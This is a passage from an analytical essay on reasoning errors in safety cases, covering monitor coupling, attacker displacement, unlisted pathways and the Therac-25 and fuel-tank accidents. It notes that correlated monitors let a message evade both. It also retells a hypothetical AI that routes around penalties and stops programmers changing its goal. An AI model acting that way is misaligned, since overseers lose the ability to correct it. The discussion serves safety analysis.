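Similarly, a language model that knows no dangerous biology because it is small and weak probably lacks other dangerous abilities too. But a model that lacks this knowledge because its developer filtered the training data may still be highly capable at everything else. Statistics from weak models would therefore exaggerate how much filtering lowers the risk.

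Common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards, raise the risk most under an AND gate, where a pathway needs all of those safeguards to fail at once. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a fault that disables both, they fail together more than 5% of the time.

In its guide to risk-informed changes at power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that a plant can defend against a cause of failure itself or against the "coupling factor" that lets one cause disable several components. Plant owners who propose a change should work out whether it would add a new common cause, make an existing one more likely, add a coupling factor or weaken a defence. The same questions apply to AI safeguards. If two monitors are built on the same language model, that model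 is a coupling factor, and a message that gets past one monitor will probably get past the other. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### Displacement

So far we have assumed that closing one pathway leaves the others unchanged. That is reasonable for rust or metal fatigue, but a person who wants to cause harm may respond to a closed route by taking another, which is called displacement.

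Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker appears who knows the system well and makes one attempt by the route most likely to work. Three routes would succeed with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 20%. The attacker takes the 60% route, so the annual risk is 6%. If the developer closes that route, the attacker takes the 50% route and the risk falls only to 5%. Closing the best route reduces the risk by the chance of an attack times the difference between that route's probability of success and the next best route's. To bring the risk down to 2%, the developer would have to close both the 60% and 50% routes.

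Before the change, attackers had no reason to use anything but the 60% route, so every successful attack used it. An analyst working from those records would estimate that 100% of harm involves that route. Putting that figure into Bayes' theorem gives a risk of zero once the route is closed, but the true risk is 5%.

Displacement may be incomplete. If a quarter of attackers give up when they find the best route closed, the risk falls to about 3.8%. The next best route may also be slower, more expensive or easier to detect. But an analyst has to estimate these effects for the system as it will be after the change. NASA similarly advises that when one equipment failure changes the system, for instance by switching on a standby unit, the analyst should define the next failure as occurring "given" the earlier one.

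The adaptive actor may also be the AI system. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes what may happen when programmers forbid bad behaviours one at a time. In its example, an AI system is meant to make people happy, and as it becomes more capable it plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so the system turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is not on the penalised list. When the programmers forbid it to administer any drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do so, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After each fix, the system seems well behaved until it becomes capable enough to find the next option. By the end, it can prevent the programmers from changing its goal, and it considers altering human brains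 to produce their own opiates.

The system searches for the action that scores highest by its goal, and a penalty rules out one group of actions without changing that goal. The next best action is then likely to be very similar to the forbidden one, since whatever made the forbidden action score well applies to the similar one too.

Arbital gives three preconditions. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can land on a similar action when the best one is blocked. It must operate in a domain too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbouring actions. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because, if a program refuses to play in the centre, a programmer can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. The completeness claim can therefore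 be proved for noughts and crosses, but almost never outside games.

The article offers an argument and an invented story, not an experiment, although it adds that people who obey only the letter of a law often behave this way. A commenter addressed as Paul accepts most of the reasoning but doubts that anyone will face the problem. Paul argues that reasonable people will not build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of improvised penalties, because that design "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. The reply is that advanced AI systems of other designs will probably also end up searching a rich space for the best option. The risk depends on this search, because a system that does not do it has no reason to drift towards actions similar to a forbidden one. For systems that do search this way, the article recommends permitting a list of approved strategies rather than forbidding a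 list of bad ones. Leaving a good strategy off the approved list makes a system somewhat less useful, which is safer than failing to forbid one that may be dangerous.

### Pathways nobody has listed

All these calculations also leave out any pathway the analyst did not think of. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident with a probabilistic risk assessment, a large model built from fault trees and similar diagrams. They call the doubt caused by such omissions completeness uncertainty, which the NRC defines as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for.

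Some of these omissions are deliberate. Analysts may leave out fires started by earthquakes because they believe these add negligible risk, or the effects of ageing because nobody agrees on how to model them. For a known omission, they can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing item could not matter much. The NRC points out that these methods work only for known omissions. For unknown ones, it relies on other methods, such as safety margins, which means building the plant to withstand more than the analysis requires.

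The NRC guide on plant changes says that the size of an unanalysed contribution to risk is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine. It suggests, among other things, applying stricter limits to the risk that the model includes. Plant owners need a convincing argument that the omitted items are insignificant when the modelled risk is close to the limit, but a qualitative argument may be enough when it is well below.

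An AI developer could at least acknowledge unlisted pathways by adding a term for them to the formula. With the 6% pathway closed, the listed pathways gave a risk of 4.0%. If unlisted ones contribute an independent 5%, the total is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 8.8%. The 5% is a guess, but leaving the term out sets the risk from unlisted pathways to zero.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

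If capable people have looked hard for another pathway and found none, that should count as some evidence that none exists. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) consider a similar inference in *The No Alternatives Argument*, where they ask whether scientists can reasonably trust a theory more because a long search has turned up no alternative. Particle physicists, for instance, strongly expected to find some version of the Higgs mechanism, partly because they knew of no other way to account for their data.

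Dawid and colleagues prove that an unsuccessful search raises the probability that the theory fits all past and future observations, provided that five conditions hold:

- Once the number of alternatives is known, the unsuccessful search has no further bearing on whether the theory fits.
- The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make an unsuccessful search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
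- More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory fits.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes it strictly more likely both that the search fails (at some level of difficulty) and that the theory fits.

The number of alternatives may be infinite, as long as nobody is certain that it is. For the finite case, let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, dⱼ the probability that the search has difficulty j, tᵢ the probability that the theory fits if there are i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of finding none at that number and difficulty. The theory and the unsuccessful search support each other if P(both) − P(theory fits) × P(search fails) is positive. That difference equals

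½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

summed over all difficulties j and all pairs of different numbers i and k. When i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and when i is larger, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never negative, and the last condition makes at least one term positive.

The argument is simpler for a safety case. Replace "the theory fits" with "the list of pathways is complete", which just means that the number of unlisted pathways is zero. If there are none, a search cannot find one, barring false alarms. So an unsuccessful search supports the completeness claim whenever it had some chance of finding an unlisted pathway if one existed. Let c be the confidence in the list before the search, and s the chance that the search would have found an unlisted pathway if there were any:

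P(complete | nothing found) = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − s))

Suppose the initial confidence that no other pathway exists, c, is 50%. If a search has a 90% chance of finding another pathway when one exists (s), finding none raises that confidence to 91%. If s is 20%, it rises only to 56%. A safety case that reports "our experts found no other pathway" without evidence about s therefore omits the most important number. A developer could estimate s by giving the same experts a system whose pathways are already known to the developer and measuring what share they find.

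Dawid and colleagues point out that when s is uncertain, an unsuccessful search is also evidence that the search was hard. Suppose s is equally likely to be 90% or 20%, and c is again 50%. After the search finds nothing, confidence in the list rises to 69%, but the probability that s is only 20% also rises, from 50% to 62%. They warn that in some cases a failure to find alternatives may support the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for us more than it supports the theory.

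Philippe van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against an empiricist, since it could convince only someone who already accepts that a theory can gain support without direct evidence. The objection has less force for safety cases, because a developer can measure how well a search method works on known systems. But the conclusion still depends heavily on the assumptions, since anyone who denies that the search could have found a pathway has no reason to be reassured when it finds none.

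Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the starting confidence c from the record of similar theories, though they describe this part of their account as informal. The equivalent in safety would be to check how often earlier lists, drawn up in a similar way for similar systems, later turned out to be incomplete.

Broad categories of pathway are easier to defend as a complete list, but each one is harder to rule out. An analyst may have good grounds to think that dangerous information can reach a model only through training or through its inputs, but poor grounds to think that a list of particular inputs is complete. Similarly, before physicists discovered the Higgs particle, they were confident about the general mechanism but not about any specific version of it.

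### Estimating new pathways from old incidents

Another approach uses a record of past incidents. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If a developer has recorded 200 incidents and 12 types have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

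If any one of the 200 incidents had come last, it would have been new to the developer only if no other incident was of the same type. This is true of 12 of the 200. If the next incident arises in the same way as the earlier ones, its chance of being new should also be about 12 in 200, or 6%. This gives an estimate for types that nobody has described, without anyone having to imagine what they are.

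The 6% is the estimated share of incidents that will be of a new type, or about three in a year with 50 incidents. It doesn't measure how much harm they would do. The estimate also depends on how incidents are classified. An analyst who divides "supplied text" into research papers, web pages and uploaded notes will probably have more types that occur only once, and so a higher estimate.

If a new system has had no incidents, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. If it has had five, each of a different type, the estimate is 100%, mainly because five incidents are too few. Using 200 incidents from an older system gives a steadier estimate, but it applies only if the new system fails in the same ways and about as often, and a new tool or a more capable model may change both. Novelty also weakens the argument from an unsuccessful search, because experts have less idea where to look and there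 is no record of earlier lists for comparable systems. The number of pathways is probably also related to the difficulty of finding them, since a complicated new system may have more pathways and make them harder to find.

The 6% estimate assumes that the next incident is a random draw from the same source as the last 200, which is not true when the attacker adapts. Someone who knows which attacks the developer has seen may choose another type because the developer is unprepared for it, so the real chance of a new type could be close to 100%. A search for unlisted pathways has the same weakness, because it covers only what the experts could find with the time and tools they had, and an attacker can start from their published list and keep looking.

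## Experiments on overlooked causes and audits of written safety cases

Psychologists have measured how often people deny the antecedent and how much weight they give to causes missing from a list. Safety engineers have looked for faulty reasoning in finished safety cases, where such errors are much harder to count.

### Conditionals with and without another cause

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne told participants that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has no essay. They could conclude that she will study late, that she won't, or that she may or may not. Only the last follows, since she might study late for another reason. Yet 46% concluded that she would not.

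Some participants read one more sentence, that she will also study late if she has textbooks to read, and 4% of them denied the antecedent. Others read instead that she will study late if the library stays open, and 63% of them denied the antecedent.

The two extra sentences correspond to different gates in a fault tree. Textbooks are a second input to an OR gate, so the student may go to the library even without an essay. Opening hours suggest an AND gate, where she needs both an essay and an open library, so having no essay would keep her at home. The participants seem to have used the extra sentence to judge whether the essay was necessary, which is the right question to ask.

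Mentioning a further condition also makes people less likely to draw valid inferences. Almost everyone told that the student does have an essay concludes that she will study late, but *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* notes that in Byrne's experiment only 38% did so after reading about the opening hours. The extra sentence gives a reason to doubt the original conditional, as if someone had added "unless the library is closed", so those who held back were not necessarily being illogical. *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning* (1999) replicated and extended these effects. Its participants could also put their background knowledge into formally correct wording, which suggests that someone writing a safety case might be able to write out a hidden premise if a reviewer asked for it.

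People can also think of other causes for themselves. In *Conditional Reasoning and Causation* (1991), Denise Cummins and colleagues had one group of students list other possible causes for the outcomes in a set of conditionals, and another group judge inferences from those conditionals. Some outcomes have many other causes, such as getting wet without jumping into a swimming pool, while others have few, such as a gun firing without someone pulling the trigger. The second group was less willing to deny the antecedent (to infer that the outcome was absent because the stated cause was absent) when the first group had found many alternatives, although nobody had mentioned any to the second group.

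*Alternative Antecedents, Probabilities and the Suppression of Fallacies* suggests that naming another cause is more reliable than leaving people to think of one. It used the selection task, in which participants decide which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if p, then q". Many choose the card showing q, although nothing on its back could break the rule. Participants made this mistake less often when a second rule gave another condition for q, but whether the accompanying story implied one other condition or several made no difference. Choosing the q card is closer to affirming the consequent than to denying the antecedent, so this evidence is indirect.

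These experiments leave open that denying the antecedent is sometimes reasonable. Cummins's results fit the probabilistic defence that Godden and Zenker discuss, because an outcome with few other causes is less likely when the usual one is absent. But someone who reasons this way relies on the causes that come to mind, and will be overconfident that the outcome won't occur if they overlook an important one.

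The tasks were also much simpler than a safety review. Each described a familiar situation in two or three sentences, and the participants had no reason to investigate further. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many safety cases contain the fallacy. The drop from 46% to 4% is more informative, because it shows that a single sentence about another cause can nearly eliminate the mistake.

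### The car that will not start

In Byrne's experiment, the experimenter supplied the other cause, but a reviewer of a safety case often has to notice that a cause is missing from someone else's list. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment on this that they published in 1978.

In one experiment, researchers gave students a fault tree for a car that will not start. Its six main branches covered problems with the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system and engine, as well as mischief. Each branch listed particular faults, and a seventh category covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told every group that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

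Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14.0%. They assigned most of the difference to the remaining branches, and the battery's share was 43.2%, compared with 26.4% among students who saw the full tree.

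The researchers repeated this comparison with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table shows how much of the removed branches' share participants moved to "other".

| Group that saw a pruned tree | Expected share for "other" | Actual share | Part of the missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
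| 26 students, without battery, fuel and engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. But the difference may be partly chance, because only 16 mechanics saw the pruned tree and the expected share came from 13 others who saw the full tree. Even so, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

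The estimates had to add up to 100, so this experiment measured only how participants divided starting failures among causes. In a second study, the researchers also asked how likely a starting failure was from any cause. People who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates than people who saw the full one. This result is more worrying for a safety case, because a shorter list of pathways made the hazard itself seem less likely.

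Slovic and colleagues explain the effect by availability, the tendency to judge something more likely when it is easier to imagine or recall. Another explanation is that the participants trusted the diagram. The instructions called the branches "major deficiencies", so they could reasonably have assumed that anything left out was minor. People who hear "if" as "only if" trust a speaker in the same way. The categories were also ambiguous. Someone who thinks of a loose wire in the ignition system might count it as a battery problem if there is no ignition branch.

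Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the cover story's credibility and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity could make the problem worse. Clearer categories would reduce ambiguity but would not help a reviewer who never thinks of the ignition as a cause.

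In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully. This agrees with the mechanics' results. Mechanics have seen thousands of cars fail, and nobody has comparable experience of a system that is about to be released, so these findings are not encouraging for new technology.

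Experts may also be too sure of their own estimates. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, who asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. Seven well-calibrated engineers with independent errors would all miss once in 128 times. But these engineers were all judging the same embankment, so they may have shared one mistaken assumption. Experts who are confident that a list of pathways is complete could likewise all be wrong for the same reason.

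Engineers who prepare safety cases have more time than these participants had, and they use hazard analysis methods designed to counter such biases. These experiments did not test how well those methods work. The pruned-tree experiment does show that an "other" category is weak protection by itself, since every participant had one and most put too little in it.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

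For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found eight publicly available safety cases and reviewed three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One was for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. Another was for a possible system-wide safety case covering all of Europe's airspace. The third was for storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Both aviation documents were preliminary, and the reviewers looked mainly at their argument diagrams.

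Two of the researchers independently read each safety case and marked any reasoning they considered faulty. They then met to agree on which of their comments identified real fallacies. The table gives the results, except for one comment on the waste store that they withdrew.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
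| Waste store | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. That count slightly misrepresents their disagreement, because the argument about aircraft separation repeatedly used one faulty inference. Reviewer B marked every instance, while Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If that inference is counted once, still only five or six of 31 fallacies were found by both.

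Low agreement suggests that a single reviewer might miss a lot, and the overlap between two reviewers allows a rough estimate of what both missed, by the mark-recapture method biologists use to count fish in a lake. In the whole-airspace case, B found four of A's ten fallacies, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the fallacies, B's total of eight implies that there were about 20, six more than the two reviewers found between them. This assumes that they worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to find. If some were obvious to both, the true number is probably higher. The numbers are too small for the estimate to be reliable, but comparing independent reviewers is one way to learn how good a search is.

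Greenwell and colleagues reviewed three documents, too few to establish their conclusion that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments, especially since one had 14 fallacies in two pages and another had two in 22 pages. The reviewers chose documents that suited them instead of sampling at random, and they already expected to find fallacies. They also judged only the arguments, not whether the aircraft or the waste store would be safe.

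The audit does contain clear examples of missing pathways. In the whole-airspace case, the argument was that the airspace is safe because each geographic area is safe. Both reviewers objected that this overlooks interactions between areas, such as one controller handing an aircraft to the next. An accident could happen at the boundary between two areas even if everyone followed the rules of their own area.

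Both reviewers found the waste store's safety case the most convincing, and it had the most ambitious claim, that the clay would be stable enough for at least the next ten million years. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues wanted the document to include some of the scenarios the panel had rejected, with its reasons, so that a critic could check the choice. They also noticed that the analysis of human intrusion considered only present-day technology and moderate developments of it. They admitted that this assumption seemed hard to avoid, but unforeseen technology could still make the analysis irrelevant.

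These results do not show how many denied antecedents there were. Seven of the 45 fallacies were omissions of key evidence or fallacious composition (inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are), the labels most likely to cover an overlooked pathway. But an author can omit evidence about many other things, and an overlooked pathway could also appear under another label.

### A fallacy missing from the list

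After the audit, Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They drew on five existing lists, including the Fallacy Files, the source of the example about the king who avoids beheading but dies anyway. They left out denying the antecedent and other formal fallacies because they thought such errors unlikely in safety arguments, since a purely deductive argument can be written in symbols and checked by machine.

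This isn't a strong reason, since authors seldom write their arguments in symbols, and a machine cannot check an unwritten conditional. As Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald argued against Burke, a person can deny the antecedent without using the word "if". The exclusion does make sense if the aim is to help reviewers recognise mistakes as they appear in the text, because a missing premise will usually look like missing evidence.

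The closest entry on the list is "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim by citing the lack of evidence against it. The example is an argument that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. Greenwell and colleagues object that it mentions no effort to find such evidence. They make an exception for arguments that cite a sufficiently exhaustive search, but do not say how a reviewer should decide what is sufficient.

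*Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, a presentation by Cassano and Maibaum on the logic of safety arguments, compares two arguments. The first is that all identified hazards have been mitigated, therefore the system is safe. The second is that pigs can fly, therefore the system is safe. As written, no rule of inference leads from the premise to the conclusion in either argument. The first looks better because readers easily skip over the word "identified" and assume that every hazard has been identified.

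Cassano and Maibaum also consider a nuclear reactor with a trip system, which should shut it down if it gets too hot. The argument is that the trip system must work because the tests were adequate and would have revealed a problem. They call this potentially fallacious unless someone has established by other means that the tests were adequate. The proxy tasks in AI safety cases also need independent evidence that they are adequate.

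They suggest that safety arguments should follow a pattern devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It has places for the evidence, the claim, a qualifier such as "presumably", the reason the evidence supports the claim, the backing for that reason, and a rebuttal that begins with "unless". The argument about the filtered biology model would then be that the model has not memorised dangerous knowledge, so presumably it cannot help a novice, unless someone gives it a text containing that knowledge. Whoever writes the argument still has to think of that exception, but the blank after "unless" at least prompts them to look for one.

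### A taxonomy of defeaters

Many safety engineers now write these "unless" statements as defeaters. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of literature for published examples and added some from their own work on small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently coded the defeaters and then agreed on seven categories:

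- logical fallacies;
- changes or faults in the operating context;
- invalid evidence;
- missing or incorrect requirements;
- weaknesses in the system's structure;
- deliberate attacks;
- uncertainty.

Defeaters include far more than faulty logic. For example, one defeater for the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete a flight is that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated. The charge reading may then be wrong even if the reasoning from it contains no errors.

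The logical category includes confusing necessary and sufficient conditions, an entry from an earlier version of Greenwell's taxonomy that does not appear in the later list of 33. Gohar and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. This argument denies the antecedent of an unstated conditional, that if a drone lacks such a system, it is unsafe.

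Gohar and colleagues' example of fallacious composition is the argument that a drone's flight will be successful if its battery is new. They object that other parts could fail. But this argument too can be read as denying the antecedent, since it rules out only one cause of failure, an old battery. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. The label hardly matters to a reviewer as long as someone notices the other parts, but anyone who counts fallacies by label will get different totals depending on how they classify the same mistake.

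An overlooked pathway could also be a missing requirement, as when a drone's diagnostics do not check its communications system. Or it could be one of the "unknown unknowns", which the taxonomy places under uncertainty and illustrates with an unforeseen phenomenon that makes the drone misidentify obstacles. This category resembles the "all other problems" branch on the car's fault tree. A reviewer can take it as a reminder that the list may be incomplete, but cannot use it to find what is missing.

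The taxonomy shows what kinds of objection people have raised, but not how common each kind is. Gohar and colleagues often found published safety cases that did not mention defeaters, and excluded them because there was nothing to classify. A defeater that everyone overlooked could not enter the taxonomy. Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on past literature may reinforce familiar patterns, and that fixed categories may make reviewers less creative. The pruned fault tree suggests this is a real danger. They leave user studies for later, as Greenwell and colleagues did with a planned trial of their own list, so neither paper shows that a taxonomy helps reviewers find more mistakes.

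### Software that looks for fallacies

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes translating each statement in a safety case into predicate logic, a symbolic language for describing objects and their properties. Software can draw a diagram of an argument without this step, but it doesn't analyze the text in each box. After the translation, it can search the statements for patterns. For example, if a safety case infers that a system is safe because each of its components is safe, the program checks for a statement about how the components interact and reports a fallacy of composition if there is none.

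To illustrate necessary and sufficient conditions, they use an argument that hazards have been mitigated. They say the argument should include the process of identifying hazards, because nobody can mitigate all the hazards without first identifying them. Their general rule is that "the system is safe" implies "the system is safe under condition 1", but not the reverse. A program that applied this rule to the filtered biology model would reject the inference from "safe when nobody supplies a text" to "safe".

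Such a program can find a missing premise but cannot verify that a premise is true, so an author could pass its check by adding "the components do not interact" without evidence. Someone also has to translate the safety case into symbols and may drop a qualification such as "identified".

Yuan and colleagues built their method into a review tool in which one person proposes an argument and another challenges it. In one example, the proposer argues that a hazard never occurred in extensive testing, and the reviewer replies that the hazard appears in an accident database. The objection comes from the reviewer's knowledge of the database, and no rule about the form of arguments would have produced it.

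They acknowledge that they have not adequately evaluated the method. They suggest testing, for example, whether it can find the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues identified by hand. This would be a useful start, but they derived the method's vocabulary from the whole-airspace safety case, one of the three in that audit. A fairer test would use safety cases that were not used to design the method.

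Language models can read a safety case in ordinary prose and suggest defeaters without the translation step. Gohar and colleagues describe early attempts, from 2024, as promising, but say that they covered only some kinds of defeater, sometimes produced false information and still needed human judgement. Models have improved greatly since then. A researcher could test a current model by removing known pathways from completed safety cases, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed branches from the car's fault tree, and measuring how many the model restores.

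## Accidents that followed the removal of one cause

The students and mechanics who overlooked branches of a fault tree were only making estimates, but engineers have made similar mistakes with machines that can kill people. In two well-documented series of accidents, engineers dealt with known causes of a hazard one at a time while other causes remained.

### The microswitch in the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s in the US and Canada gave six patients massive overdoses. No official accident investigation took place, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs events from government documents, letters and lawsuit depositions. Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how the manufacturer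 developed and managed the software.

The machine produced X-rays by firing an electron beam at a metal target, which required a far stronger beam than treatment with electrons did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and microswitches reported the turntable's position to the computer. If the strong beam reached a patient without passing through the target, the patient received a massive overdose.

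A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), blamed a brief microswitch failure, although its engineers could neither reproduce the failure nor find anything wrong with the switch. AECL modified its machines, including one in Yakima, Washington, on 5 and 6 September. In a letter dated 16 September, it claimed that the modifications had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000).

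In standard form, the argument is:

1. If a Therac-25 gives a massive overdose, a microswitch has failed. (False)
2. The modifications make an overdose from a microswitch failure at least 100,000 times less likely.
3. Therefore a massive overdose is at least 100,000 times less likely.

AECL did not state line 1, but the conclusion depends on it. At most, AECL had reason to believe the converse, that a failed microswitch could cause an overdose.

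The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement also required all the other causes together to have contributed no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk. If microswitch failures had accounted for 90% of the risk, eliminating them would have reduced the total only tenfold. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have combined the probability of a microswitch failure with the failure probabilities of the other safety devices, as under an AND gate. Such a calculation would have left out the software, which had nearly full responsibility for safety. AECL's first safety analysis of the machine had also left out the software.

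In December 1985, a woman treated at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. Hospital staff considered the slotted trays that shaped the beam, her chemotherapy and her heating pad, which they X-rayed to compare its wires with the stripes, but they found no explanation. When they asked AECL, it replied in February 1986 that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL based this reply partly on the 100,000-fold improvement it had calculated from the repair of one switch. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed the calculation too, and so had not suspected an overdose.

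The next two overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already read the first entry and did not register the change during the eight seconds or so it took to set up the beam for X-rays. Another part registered the change and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. A perfect microswitch would not have prevented the overdose, because the turntable was in the position the corrected entry required.

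AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. One of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they suggested that the man had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault that could have caused a shock. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. It depended on how fast she typed, and AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

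In January 1987, a different software fault caused another overdose at Yakima. While setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a value above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check, even if the microswitches were working properly.

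By then, officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had stopped assuming that the latest fault was the last. One wrote in February 1987 that AECL's software fix might correct the problem seen at Yakima, but that the machine's history gave no reason to rule out other dangerous faults. The agency already knew of two such faults. In June, after AECL had revised its plan of corrections four times, the company's new safety analysis revealed four potentially hazardous subsystems that the plan did not cover.

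The Therac-20, an older machine, had the same software fault that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the fault was only a nuisance because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, and a physicist there found that the students' unusual ways of editing entries were triggering the fault.

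AECL eventually gave the Therac-25 a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit works whatever caused the pulse, so nobody has to identify the software fault in advance. Edward Miller, an FDA official, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. His claim is narrower and better supported than AECL's, though it covers only overdoses that such features can detect.

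A hardware backup circuit has to be independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, looking back after thirty years, Leveson observes that when engineers still use hardware backups, they often control them with software, which reintroduces a common cause of failure.

### Fuel tanks and ignition sources

An airliner's fuel tank can explode only if it contains a flammable mixture of fuel vapour and air, and something ignites the mixture. Let V be the flammable mixture and I₁ to Iₙ the possible ignition sources. The explosion, E, then has this fault tree:

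E = V and (I₁ or I₂ or ... or Iₙ)

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction, and Maintenance* (2001) explains that regulators and manufacturers long assumed that flammable vapour was always present in fuel tanks and concentrated on ignition sources. The reasoning was valid, since a tank cannot explode if nothing ignites the vapour. But it depended on the list of ignition sources being complete, because an unlisted source could also ignite the vapour.

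The FAA's *Boeing 747-100* recounts how many of the protections against fuel tank ignition followed accidents. In 1963, lightning ignited a fuel tank and destroyed a Pan Am 707 over Maryland, and the research that followed led to rules on lightning protection. A 1967 rule limited temperatures inside tanks so that no hot surface could ignite the vapour. In 1976, lightning ignited a tank on an Iranian Air Force 747 near Madrid. In 1990, the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 less than a year old exploded on the ground in Manila, killing eight people. Investigators never confirmed what had ignited the vapour. As a precaution, 737 operators had to stop running fuel pumps for long periods in an empty centre tank.

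On 17 July 1996, the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after take-off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. The tank held only about 50 gallons, and air-conditioning units beneath it had been running for two and a half hours. In a test flight that recreated these conditions, the vapour in the tank reached 145°F before the aircraft taxied. Vapour from ordinary jet fuel can ignite at about 100°F at sea level, and at lower temperatures higher up.

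In its report *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean* (2000), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, considered possible ignition sources from lightning to a missile fragment. The board judged most of them very unlikely and thought the most likely was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage along the fuel gauge's wiring. This is also an inference from a list, but the board stated that it could not determine the source with certainty, although it was certain about the flammable vapour.

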